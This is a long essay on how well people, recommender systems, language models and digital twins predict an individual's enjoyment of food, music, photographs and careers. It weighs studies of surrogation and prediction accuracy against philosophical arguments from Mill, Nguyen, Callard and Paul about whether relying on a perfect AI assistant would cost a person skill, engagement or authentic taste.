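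Correcting a known bias may not help much either. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) gave a simulated assistant an exact description of a person's excessive caution. When the riskier option was better, the assistant raised her total payoff from 82.0 to 84.1, which could have been chance, while an unbiased player got 100.4. When the safer option was better, the assistant lowered her payoff from 161.4 to 159.2, because her caution had already been helping her.

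Like the simplest bandit model, the assistive bandit gives each dish a fixed average. If she got bored with the dumplings, the assistant would be slow to find her something better, because its trials become rarer over time. After a year, they would be about 39 nights apart, so each of three dishes would be tried about once every four months. An assistant that expected her tastes to change would have to keep experimenting more often, and she would keep getting some meals she liked less.

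Most recent work on assistance avoids the problem by assuming she knows what she wants. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant pursue a goal that only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) both take this approach, so their assistants have to learn her goal but not help her discover it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets her preferences change from round to round, but not in response to what she and the assistant do. It proves that if an adversary can set her preferences in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help. That is a worst case, and boredom with dumplings is probably much easier to handle. Careers are harder, because a job the assistant picked for her to try could change what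 she wanted from the next one.

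## How well other people and algorithms predict what someone will enjoy

An assistant that could predict the young woman's tastes before she ate anything could spare her most of the bad dinners in those trials. Its predictions will look better or worse depending on what they are compared with.

Suppose the assistant predicts that a user will rate a concert 6 out of 10, and she goes and rates it 7. The table lists four other numbers she could have used instead of the assistant's prediction, and what it would mean if the assistant were usually closer than each of them to her actual rating.

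| Alternative | Example | If the assistant is usually closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own forecast, from reading the programme | 3 | She should trust the assistant over her own hunch |
| A friend's guess about her | 5 | It predicts her better than someone who knows her |
| A stranger's enjoyment of the same concert | 9 | It is a better guide than one other person's taste |
| Her own rating when she hears the same music two weeks later | 8 | Its errors are smaller than the changes in her own ratings |

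If an assistant knew nothing about a person and simply predicted the average audience rating, it would often be more accurate than that person's own guess or a prediction based on a random stranger's taste. So it matters which comparison a study makes, and whether it also checks the assistant's prediction against the average.

### Asking someone who has already tried it

Surrogation is predicting one's enjoyment of an experience from the report of someone who has already had it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared surrogation with people's own forecasts in two experiments.

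Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes an experiment in which female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his hometown and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment on the same scale, then rated the date afterwards. The women who saw another woman's rating had forecasting errors 49% smaller than those who saw the photograph and profile.

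The experiment was small. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports 33 women, while the paper's abstract reports 25. The two figures would agree if eight women went first and each rated a different man, and the abstract counted only the other 25.

In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story and were told that a fellow student would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. All of them got the worst type, whose members supposedly "seek contentment rather than challenge". Half had predicted their reaction after reading descriptions of the three types. The other half had predicted it after learning only how one earlier student had felt about getting the worst type, and their prediction errors were 63% smaller.

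Most people did not expect this result. After their dates, 84% of the women thought a photograph and profile would better predict how much they would enjoy their next date. A separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the personality experiment, also expected the descriptions to work better.

In the speed-date experiment, the other woman's rating may have affected the date itself. After making her forecast, each woman saw the information she had missed, so all of them had read the rating before they met the man. If reading a high rating put a woman in a good mood, the rating came true partly for that reason, and forecasts based on it would look more accurate than they should. Each woman also made her forecast with only one of the two kinds of information, so the experiment can't show whether using both would have made the forecasts even more accurate.

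Surrogation (using another person's reaction to predict your own) works better than imagination when people react similarly and imagine events badly, and worse when the opposite is true, according to *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, as quoted in a blog post of the same name (Bownds, 2009). The paper says there is no way to know which situation is more typical of everyday life.

Gilbert seems to think that people rarely differ much. He tells Lambert in *Pleasure by Proxy* that everybody likes ice cream more than gall-bladder surgery, and predicts that two random people who ranked all possible human experiences would agree almost completely. That may be true, but the young woman has to choose between strawberry and chocolate, which Gilbert gives as an example of where people do differ. A single stranger can tell her less when her options are more alike.

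How well other people's ratings predict someone's own depends on how much people's tastes vary. Suppose ratings of a dish have a standard deviation of 2 points. A diner's rating will then typically differ from the average by 2 points, and from a random stranger's by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, because the stranger has quirks too. If the standard deviation is only half a point, those differences fall to 0.5 and about 0.7 points. An assistant can read hundreds of reviews and predict from their average, which avoids the error due to one stranger's quirks but not the error due to the diner's own.

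In a report to the National Science Foundation, which funded the work, Gilbert's team says that a friend's report and a stranger's were equally useful, though people thought the friend's would be more useful. Gilbert had earlier expected friends to be better surrogates than strangers, since people tend to befriend those who share their preferences. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, likewise report that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. Gilbert's team also found in a Korean sample that people made too little use of other people's reports.

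Gilbert's collaborators ran these follow-ups. Walsh and Ayton (2009), who were not part of that group, studied forecasts about living with different health conditions. They also found that other people's reports improved the forecasts and that people gave those reports too little weight. This supports the general idea, but it does not replicate the speed-dating study.

### What friends get wrong

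A friend can tell someone whether he enjoyed something, and he can also use what he knows about her to guess whether she will. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) had people and recommender systems predict which jokes a person would find funny. They chose jokes because people should have many advantages over recommender systems in predicting what someone will find funny. The recommender systems still predicted better than strangers, friends and family did.

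People were still reluctant to rely on the systems, partly because they believed that the way humans make recommendations was easier to understand. If a friend tells someone she will like a joke because she likes puns, she can check that reason against her own taste, but a predicted score gives her no reason to check. Reasoning that is easy to follow doesn't make a guess more accurate, though, and in this study friends were less accurate than the systems.

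People with unusual tastes have a reason to be wary of recommenders. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) cites a 2008 study in which strangers could outperform an automated system for these users. That system is now very old, but the same problem appears in newer research.

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) suggests why human guesses go wrong. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants from 1 to 5, and a language model interviewed them individually about their tastes. The researchers then built a system that used each person's interview and 255 of their ratings to predict the other 45.

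The participants also did the same task. Each one studied the 255 ratings and the interview results of five others and tried to predict those people's remaining ratings. The participants had larger errors than any other predictor in the study, including one that just used the average rating of the other 29 people.

Guessers tended to guess too high when they liked a photograph more than the other person did, and too low when they liked it less. This held for all 30 participants, averaged over the five people each one guessed for. So even with hundreds of ratings in front of them, people partly based their guesses on their own taste. If friends do this too, their guesses about her are partly surrogate reports.

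### Closer than her own second rating

Abe and colleagues also asked participants to rate the same 45 photographs again more than two weeks later. The system's predictions were closer to the original ratings than these new ratings were. The researchers conclude that an AI system may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

A system can predict someone's first rating better than her own second rating does, even when its estimate of her taste is off by almost as much as her mood shifts her ratings. Suppose a young woman has a settled opinion of each photograph, but her mood shifts her rating by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two of her ratings of the same photograph will typically differ by √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points, because each includes a different mood. A system that knew her settled opinion exactly would typically miss her first rating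 by only 0.5 points. If its estimate of her settled opinion were off by 0.4 points, it would typically miss by √(0.5² + 0.4²), or about 0.64 points, which is still closer than her second rating.

Comparing a person's ratings of the same thing at different times helps show how accurate any prediction could be. If someone would give a photograph a 3 one week and a 4 a few weeks later, no assistant can reliably predict which rating she will give, and she has little reason to care about errors of that size. Her taste might also have changed, and two ratings can't distinguish that from a change of mood.

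The system also had a lot of data from each person. Rating a photograph takes a few seconds, so 255 ratings took each person about an hour. At one dinner a night, 255 dinners would take more than eight months. By then the young woman would know quite well what she liked, and the prediction would extend what she had learned about her tastes rather than replace the learning.

Most of the accuracy seems to have come from each person's own ratings and from what people in general like. A conventional image model trained on average ratings and then on the person's own, without an interview, had an average error of 0.561 points. The full system, which added the interview and descriptions of what the pictures meant, reduced this by about 2%, to 0.549. The improvement was larger for the photographs people loved, with the average error falling by 21% for those a person rated 5. These photographs matter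 most to someone looking for a favourite, but there were only 59 such ratings, from a group of 25 men and 5 women.

### Choosing between lives

Choices such as a career are at the opposite extreme from the photographs, which are easy to try and have a long record, because the young woman can't build up a record at all. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote short biographies of imaginary people, covering their work, family, income, hobbies and death, and asked about 2,900 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Some participants saw one pair again about four weeks later.

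The study reports how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with a person's choices. Because there were two options and people picked each about equally often, the correlation is roughly the share of cases where the prediction matched the choice minus the share where it didn't. The percentages below are based on this approximation.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
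| --- | --- | --- |
| Another respondent's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did, but it didn't need to know anything about that person to do so. One respondent's choice reflects his own unusual tastes and a fair amount of carelessness, just as one stranger's dinner rating does. A predictor that always gave the majority's answer would avoid both problems.

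Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 mostly picked the life that most people prefer. Under their model, about 80% of people truly prefer the same life in a typical pair, and GPT-5.4 picked that life 86% to 92% of the time. If it had always done so, the correlation would have been 0.38 or 0.39, only slightly higher than the actual one.

They also gave the model the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added answers to eight questions on attitudes to things like work, money, risk and long life. Neither version meaningfully improved its predictions. They say they cannot establish whether a language model can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

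A predictor could do better than GPT-5.4's 68%. The study's model assumes that people answer at random 30% of the time and otherwise follow their true preferences. Under that assumption, an assistant that knew someone's true preferences would match their choices about 85% of the time, because it would be right in the other 70% of cases and half of the random ones. The 17-point gap is a rough measure of how much GPT-5.4 was missing about individuals.

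Carelessness may not explain all of the 30%, however, because people may form a preference between two lives only when asked, and form a different one a month later. Someone given a perfect prediction of her answer would still learn only which life she prefers to read about, which might not be the one she would enjoy more.

### When to follow the majority

The majority's taste is a good first guess at what someone will enjoy. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) studied when a person should stop following it. They used a dataset in which some 14,000 people had each rated the same 100 jokes, which let them hide some of a person's ratings, predict them from other people's, and check the predictions.

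They compared several strategies that someone could use to choose between options she hasn't tried:

- Follow the whole crowd, by taking everyone's average rating.
- Follow the one person whose past ratings are most like hers.
- Take the average of a small group of people with similar ratings.
- Use everyone's ratings, but give more weight to people who are more similar.

An invented example in the paper shows how these strategies can conflict. Sofia is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*, which five of her friends have already seen. She and these friends have all rated three other films. The table also shows how closely each friend's ratings of those three films correlate with hers.

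| Friend | Correlation with Sofia | *Batman* | *Fantastic Four* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob | 1.00 | 2 | 2.5 |
| John | 0.98 | 5 | 2 |
| Linda | 0.93 | 5 | 3 |
| Mary | 0.16 | 1 | 3 |
| Lou | −1.00 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average | | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The average rating favours *Batman*. Bob, who gave the same ratings as Sofia to all three films they had both rated, slightly prefers *Fantastic Four*. But John's ratings were almost as similar to hers, and he loved *Batman*. Three films are far too few to tell whether Bob or John shares her taste, and if she follows the wrong person, she would have done better to follow the average.

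The simulations gave the same result on a large scale. People with little experience did best by choosing what the crowd liked most, despite differences in taste, because they couldn't yet tell who was similar to them. People with more experience could do better by relying mostly on similar others. This was true for almost everyone in the dataset, but the amount of experience they needed before switching helped varied a lot. For people with mainstream tastes who were about equally similar to everyone else, the crowd predicted their tastes so well that relying heavily on similarity never did better.

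People with unusual tastes had the most to gain from finding similar others, because the average was a poor guide to what they would enjoy. But a newcomer with unusual tastes can't learn who shares them until she has tried enough things, and she may not even know that her tastes are unusual. For her, each trial has a benefit that the café calculation left out, because it also improves the predictions about everything she hasn't tried.

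These simulations tested strategies on real people's ratings of jokes, and nobody had to decide whom to follow. Jokes are also quick to rate, whereas few people have tried more than a handful of careers, so it is harder to find out who shares one's taste in them.

### Digital twins

A language model might get around this. If it knew enough about the young woman in general, it could perhaps predict how she would react to something without her ratings of similar things. Researchers have tested this idea with digital twins, which are language models that use detailed information about one person to answer questions as that person would.

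Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins of people from their answers to about 500 questions on their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, on topics such as news, luxury goods and jobs. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%.

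The twins' average accuracy was about 75%, which was not statistically better than that of a model given only 14 basic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party. Random answers scored 63%. The detailed information made the twins slightly better at distinguishing between people. On a typical question, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was about 0.2.

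Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, work out what the twins were missing. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, then split the deviation into three parts. Suppose a curry's average rating is 70 out of 100, and the young woman gives it 45. She might generally rate dishes 5 points higher than others do, but her dislike of this curry might lower her rating by 28 points and a bad mood might lower it by another 2, which gives 70 + 5 − 28 − 2 = 45.

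Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part from a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They counted anything that lasted between the two occasions as stable. The table shows how much of the variation around the average came from each part, and how much of it a twin based on GPT-4.1-mini recovered.

| Part of the deviation | In the example | Share of the variation | Recovered by the twin |
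| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's general tendency | +5 | 6.4% | About a third |
| Her reaction to this particular thing | −28 | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | −2 | 38.8% | None, as it is unpredictable |

Most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's is therefore stable but specific to each question, and the twin missed nearly all of it. The studies by Peng and colleagues asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to use this dataset to estimate the noise in those studies. By that estimate, a twin with the full personal record recovered about 9% of the stable reactions to particular questions.

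Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a simple baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers for everyone. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This makes some earlier results look less impressive. For example, one study had reported that digital twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89% and the baseline reached 93%.

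The twins used some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person the predictions meant for someone else, the small link between predicted and actual deviations almost disappeared. But better models didn't strengthen that link much. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 on the studies by Peng and colleagues. Training two of the models further on people's answers made them worse at predicting reactions to particular questions. Newer models might still do better, but they can't recover information missing from the record.

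It is unclear how much of the problem is missing information and how much is the model's failure to use the information it has. Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same personal records, along with other people's answers to each question. It accounted for about twice as much of the individual variation as the language model in one dataset and about three times as much in another. Much as a recommender system does, it could learn, for instance, that people with a certain profile tend to dislike a particular thing. So the records contained useful information that the language model missed, but even the statistical model left most of the variation unexplained.

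The best predictor was the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the stable reactions to particular questions, compared with 10% for the twin. An assistant that knows only the young woman's age, personality and views on saving money has the kind of information the twin had, and can predict little about whether she will like coriander. Seeing how she reacts to a curry would give it evidence closer to an earlier answer.

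### What kind of record helps

The average predicted better than the language models in Ahn and colleagues' datasets, but worse than most of the AI systems in the photograph study. Some of those systems were language models given only 12 of the person's ratings. People in the photograph study were asked about things very similar to what they had already rated, whereas the twins had to use general facts about a person to predict answers on other subjects. A dozen ratings of similar things may therefore be more useful than hundreds of answers about other subjects. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different tasks and the average in the photograph study came from only 29 people.

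Results within the twin studies are consistent with this. Ahn and colleagues found that the twin predicted people's individual reactions far better on questions about policies they supported than on other questions. The records included each person's political party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting views on policies but very little in predicting most other things.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) had more success with digital twins of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. The best twins' answers had a correlation of 0.59 with people's own, about three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. However, the questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, so many were probably closely related to something the person had already answered. The twins were also more accurate with a person's raw answers than with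 a written summary of them, which is a reason for an assistant to keep a list of what someone ate and how much they liked it, rather than a note that they are adventurous.

All of these digital twins predicted survey answers. Someone's answer about whether she would apply for a job doesn't measure how much she would enjoy it. A vocational test has a similar problem, because it uses her answers about her interests to predict how much she would enjoy work she has never done. An average would also be a weak basis for deciding on behalf of one person, such as a patient too ill to say what treatment she wants.

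Romantic attraction may be the hardest thing to predict. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2017) used machine learning to predict attraction at speed-dating events from long questionnaires the daters had filled in beforehand about their traits and what they wanted in a partner. The models could partly predict how much a person would like her dates in general, and how much her dates would like her. But they failed to predict which particular people she would like more than those general tendencies implied. The digital twins mostly failed to predict this kind of individual reaction too.

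It also suggests a reason surrogation worked on Gilbert's speed dates. Another woman's rating is some evidence of how pleasant a man is to talk to for five minutes, which most women would probably notice and a profile might not reveal. It is much weaker evidence of whether he and one particular woman will be attracted to each other.

None of these studies tests whether a language model can predict how much the young woman will enjoy the dishes on an unfamiliar menu. To test that, researchers would have her and the model each forecast how much she would enjoy several new dishes, then let her eat them. Gilbert and his co-authors ran a similar test with a stranger's report in place of the model. The model's forecasts would probably be more accurate than hers too, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people like. It would be more informative to test whether the model could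 predict her enjoyment better than the restaurant's average rating does, and how many of her past dinners it would need data on to do so.

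## Whether finding out for oneself has value of its own

All the predictors studied so far make mistakes, which is a reason to be careful with them. To see whether relying on predictions has any other drawback, suppose the young woman has an assistant that can score any dish, album or career from 0 to 10, and she always agrees with the score once she has tried the thing. It also correctly predicts how her tastes will change. Would she lose anything by always following its recommendations?

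She wouldn't lose any enjoyment. The scores already include the pleasure of searching and any extra satisfaction people get from making their own choices, so if she would enjoy rummaging through a record shop more than playing the record the assistant had picked, the assistant would send her to the shop. She would still eat the dinners and hear the music, and would give up only the disappointments, the comparing and the deciding.

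People who think she would still lose something may have any of these claims in mind, and often run them together:

- Searching builds skill. Someone who has chosen many dinners gets better at choosing dinners, and perhaps at choosing in general.
- Searching makes a preference her own. A taste she found for herself belongs to her in a way that a taste she got from an assistant doesn't.
- Searching is good in itself, even if she would have ended up with the same tastes and skills without it.

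Philosophers have made similar distinctions. Martínez Marín, in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, separates understanding why a painting is good from identifying with one's taste in paintings. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, write that people who make decisions with help from AI can lose competence, if they become worse at judging for themselves, or authenticity, if their values stop being their own.

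### Mill and the use of judgement

John Stuart Mill asked much the same question in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that a man who let others choose his plan of life might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what such a man would be worth as a human being. His argument comes to this:

1. Abilities such as foresight, judgement and self-control develop only with use, as muscles do.
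2. A person who chooses her own way of life has to use all of them, but a person who lets others choose only has to imitate.
3. Having these abilities is an important part of a good life.
4. So a person who lets others choose for her loses something important, even if they choose well.

The first two premises are plausible however good the assistant is. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students gave better feedback on one another's work when an AI tool prompted them. Once they no longer had the tool, their comments became shorter and more generic, so they had apparently learned little from it. Buijsman and colleagues also cite financial professionals who reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks without it.

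The third premise is easier to question. If judgement is good only because it helps her choose well, she no longer needs it to choose her dinner. Buijsman and colleagues accept this for some skills. They say a programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone may have lost nothing that matters if she writes better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control their own values. They also worry that users can't tell when to overrule real AI systems, which seldom warn them of a likely mistake, but this concern doesn't apply to an assistant that is always right.

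She would still need judgement for questions that aren't about enjoyment. The assistant can tell her how much she would enjoy the planning job, but not whether it would be right to take it after promising the school she would come. If people learn to handle such questions partly by choosing their own careers, following the assistant would leave her worse at them. Choosing between noodle dishes probably teaches her much less.

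The assistant would also save her time. If she now spends three hours a week looking for restaurants and music, she would gain about 150 hours a year. By spending them learning the piano or helping to run a tenants' association, she would exercise more of the abilities Mill values than she does by searching. This is a good reply to Mill as long as she still decides some things herself, so it fails if she also asks the assistant how to spend those hours.

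Mill had a second argument, about what other people can learn from her:

1. People are fallible, and most of what they believe about how to live is at best half true.
2. They can find out what a way of life is worth by seeing how it goes in practice.
3. So people should be free to make "different experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others.

Mill's argument depends on people being fallible. If her neighbours had the same assistant, they wouldn't need to watch her spend two years in a classroom to find out whether they would enjoy teaching. They might still learn other things from her, such as whether a teacher can also be a good parent. Mill also concluded only that people should be free to experiment when they see fit, which is compatible with someone freely choosing to ask an assistant instead.

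A real assistant would get most of its knowledge from people who had tried things, so if everyone followed its advice, it would have little to learn from when a new kind of job or music came along.

### Listening as a game

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being wrong. He starts from a puzzle. People work hard to judge art correctly, and will watch a film again to make sure they haven't missed anything. But if they only wanted correct judgements, they should take them from experts, as they do in medicine, and most people think there is something wrong with doing that. He explains it as follows:

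1. When people appreciate art, they aim at correct judgements, but the main value lies in the activity of trying to reach them.
2. Someone who accepts another person's verdict skips this activity.
3. So she misses the main value of appreciating art, even if the verdict is correct.

Nguyen compares this with games. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line, but taking a taxi there would miss the point. Nguyen and his spouse both try to win when they play board games, but they avoid strategy guides because the games would no longer be exciting if one of them got much better than the other.

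In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen applies the argument to prediction. He grants that an advanced machine-learning system might accurately predict which action films will be awesome, and that people could be justified in believing its predictions. They would still have a reason not to adopt its verdicts as their own, because they want to do the perceiving and judging themselves.

This objection applies to only some uses of the perfect assistant. Nguyen does not object to recommendations, and he thinks experts can guide people to films that will hold their attention for a long time. If the assistant picks an album and the young woman then listens to it and makes up her own mind, she has skipped only the search. The objection applies when the assistant tells her that the album is a masterpiece and she repeats this at work without playing it, because she has then skipped listening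 to it and judging it for herself.

A harder case in between is Brandon, a man Nguyen imagines going round museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks at every painting the guide mentions and finds every detail it describes. He accepts its judgement only when he can see what it means, but he never looks at anything else or forms a view without it. He has seen the paintings for himself, but Nguyen thinks he lacks control over his own attention, and that his life with art is much poorer than that of a woman who jumps to conclusions about films she hasn't seen but thinks hard about the ones she has. An assistant that told the young woman what to listen for, moment by moment, would put her in Brandon's position, while one that only picked her albums wouldn't, or not to the same extent.

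One of Riggle's objections in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing* is that accepting someone else's verdict needn't end the engagement with art that Nguyen values, and could start it. If a listener takes an assistant's word that an album is wonderful, she has a reason to play it and to listen for what makes it wonderful. The value of engaging with art could therefore support a rule that permits borrowing opinions just as well as a rule against it.

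Riggle also thinks Nguyen undervalues the judgements themselves. Someone may care a great deal about her belief that Impressionist painting is excellent, and would be troubled to wake up without it. Riggle thinks such beliefs are precious partly because people formed them themselves and partly because the beliefs make them who they are. If so, knowing one's own taste is an achievement, like self-knowledge, whatever activities it leads to. In Riggle's own account, the highest good in aesthetic life is a community in which people choose freely what to love, stay open to what is around them, and help one another do both. If two friends did whatever their assistants recommended, they could still dance and talk about music together, but neither would have made many choices for the other to respond to.

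The first objection seems right about verdicts that lead people to listen to the music, but it doesn't refute Nguyen's main point, because someone who stops at the verdict still misses the experience of listening. The second objection is less convincing where it relies on people having formed their beliefs themselves. A man who got his love of a football club from his father may care about it as much as anything he found on his own.

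Nguyen limits the argument's scope. He suspects that the rule against adopting other people's verdicts is modern and specific to a tradition derived from Western Europe, and calls it "one game among many". The rule doesn't apply to an art historian tracing how a style of brushwork spread, who wants to get the facts right and sometimes ought to rely on colleagues. It also need not apply to someone who plays background music while she cooks. She isn't trying to judge the music, so an assistant can choose it without her losing anything Nguyen values.

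### Tastes that take work

The music that the young woman's colleague plays raises a different problem, because she can't yet hear what is good about it. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, has written about people in this position. She often uses the example of a student in a music appreciation class who, as The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Aspiration* mentions, has to work to keep herself awake. In an interview excerpted by Leiter Reports (2018), Callard asks what reason such a student has for going. The student might say that classical music is valuable, but she presumably doesn't see its value yet, or she wouldn't need the class.

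Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes two ways of improving oneself. In self-cultivation, a person gains skills or habits that serve the values she already has, such as when someone who loves eating well learns to cook. In aspiration, she works to acquire a value she doesn't have. Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* argues that the music student acts on a special kind of reason, which allows for the fact that she can't fully appreciate the value she is pursuing and wants to appreciate it better. Applied to prediction, the argument would go like this:

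1. People can acquire some values only by working towards them.
2. Until they have done the work, their existing tastes don't reflect those values.
3. So a forecast based only on someone's existing tastes will leave those values out.
4. So if she relies on such forecasts, she will pass over things she could have come to love.

This is a serious problem for a real assistant that extrapolates from her past orders. The perfect assistant avoids it, because it isn't limited to her existing tastes. It could tell her that she will rate the first ten concerts a 2 and every concert after the fortieth a 9. In this case the forecast can't replace the experience, because she has to sit through the forty concerts to acquire the taste, but it can stop her from giving up at the tenth.

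But her reason for going would be different. If she goes because the assistant has promised her a 9, she is pursuing enjoyment, which she already values. Callard would presumably count that as self-cultivation, although the student might come to care about music for its own sake along the way, as many people who joined a choir to meet someone must have done.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her students have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. It calls them "curiously anhedonic", meaning that they seem to take no pleasure in anything. If most people who take up classical music already like some of it, a good forecast could use their existing tastes as a clue to what they will come to love. Callard's description probably fits a few demanding pursuits better than it fits most acquired tastes.

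But even a perfect forecast of enjoyment doesn't show what is most worth learning to love. Suppose the assistant tells the young woman that, after forty evenings, she would rate her enjoyment of both classical concerts and slot machines at a 9. She might still reasonably think that one is more worthwhile than the other.

Nguyen illustrates the difference with his own experience. He used to eat TV dinners and fast food and was happy with anything crunchy and salty. Then travelling with a friend who knew about food changed his tastes. Back in his small town, he no longer liked the burgers and fish sticks, and he had to go a long way for a meal he did like. As an invented example, suppose he ate 310 dinners a year and rated each a 7 before the trip, for a total of 2,170 points. Afterwards, he rated 300 of them a 4 and ten a 10, for a total of 1,300. An assistant designed only to maximize his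 enjoyment would have advised him against the trip.

Nguyen believes his life got better in some important ways because he learned something. If he is right, he would have lost something by following the assistant. But he is judging the trip by tastes he acquired on it. If he had stayed home, he would still like fish sticks and see nothing to regret.

### Experiences that change the chooser

L. A. Paul discusses larger changes of this kind in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, can't know what it tastes like from a description. Other experiences change what a person cares about. Paul is most interested in experiences that do both, and her main example from ordinary life is having a child. Her argument is roughly this:

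1. People usually try to make a big personal choice by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and picking the one they prefer.
2. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one would be like for her.
3. Having a child may also change her preferences, so the preferences she has now may not be the ones she will live with.
4. So she can't rationally make this choice in the usual way.

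The natural reply is that she can ask parents how it turned out for them, or look at studies of how satisfied parents are, instead of trying to imagine it. This applies surrogation to a whole way of life. She only needs to know how good the outcome would be, just as someone who has never broken a leg knows enough to avoid it without knowing exactly what it feels like.

Paul responds first that studies report averages, which may not apply to the person choosing. The perfect assistant removes this difficulty because its forecast is about that person. Paul's second point concerns a woman who has always wanted children but decides against them only because of data showing she would be happier without them. Paul thinks she has stopped deciding from her own point of view and has chosen as if for a stranger, which is a loss of authenticity in a decision this personal.

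The second part still applies even if the assistant predicts perfectly, but it is weaker than it first appears. Taking good evidence into account is normally part of deciding for oneself. A runner who gives up marathons because her doctor has shown her a scan of her knee is still deciding from her own point of view, since she cares about being able to walk. Likewise, if the young woman cares about being happy, she can use a reliable forecast of her happiness. She would lose authenticity only if she treated the forecast as final even when she cared more about something else.

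Paul's third premise gives a better reason to hesitate. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. All their friends have done it, and say that it is marvellous and that no human can understand it. The friends may be sincere, and right about how much a new vampire will enjoy it, but they are reporting what vampires like. A reader who now finds drinking blood horrible doesn't have to accept that she should become someone who enjoys it. The perfect assistant would correctly give vampirism a 10, but the reader could still refuse without making a mistake.

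Paul suggests that people can instead make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Finding out then has a value separate from how enjoyable the experience turns out to be. The assistant can't supply that value without the experience, but following its advice wouldn't remove all of it. Someone who goes into teaching on its recommendation still discovers what teaching does to her, and misses only the discoveries it advises against. Paul's suggestion therefore matters most when someone is curious about a life the assistant predicts she would like slightly less than another.

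### Whose taste it is

Mill thought that a sensible person's own way of laying out his life was best "because it is his own mode", even if it wasn't the best in itself. Many people have a similar thought about taste. The argument would be:

1. A preference is a person's own only if she reached it through her own search.
2. Someone who follows the assistant doesn't search.
3. So the preferences she ends up with aren't her own.

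An obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody's tastes would pass this test. Parents decide what children eat, companies decide what is in the shops, and the young woman heard her colleague's music only because he kept playing it. If those influences don't stop a taste from being a person's own, it is hard to see why the assistant's influence should.

A similar objection comes up in the debate about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudges in general, because someone has to present the choice somehow and so nudges are inevitable. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, replies that living in cities doesn't make urban planning inevitable, since many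 old cities took shape gradually without anyone planning them, and that people can likewise come across choices that nobody designed to steer them. He worries that AI agents could bring nudging into every part of life, as "autocomplete for life".

The same distinction applies to taste. The colleague wasn't trying to turn her into a jazz listener, and her other friends influence her in different directions, so she has to work out what she thinks. If one assistant picks all her music, it has more control over her taste than any one of these friends. The distinction isn't perfect, since parents who book piano lessons and companies that advertise also plan what people will like. It gives her a reason to watch planned influences more closely, but they may still have shaped a taste she found by searching.

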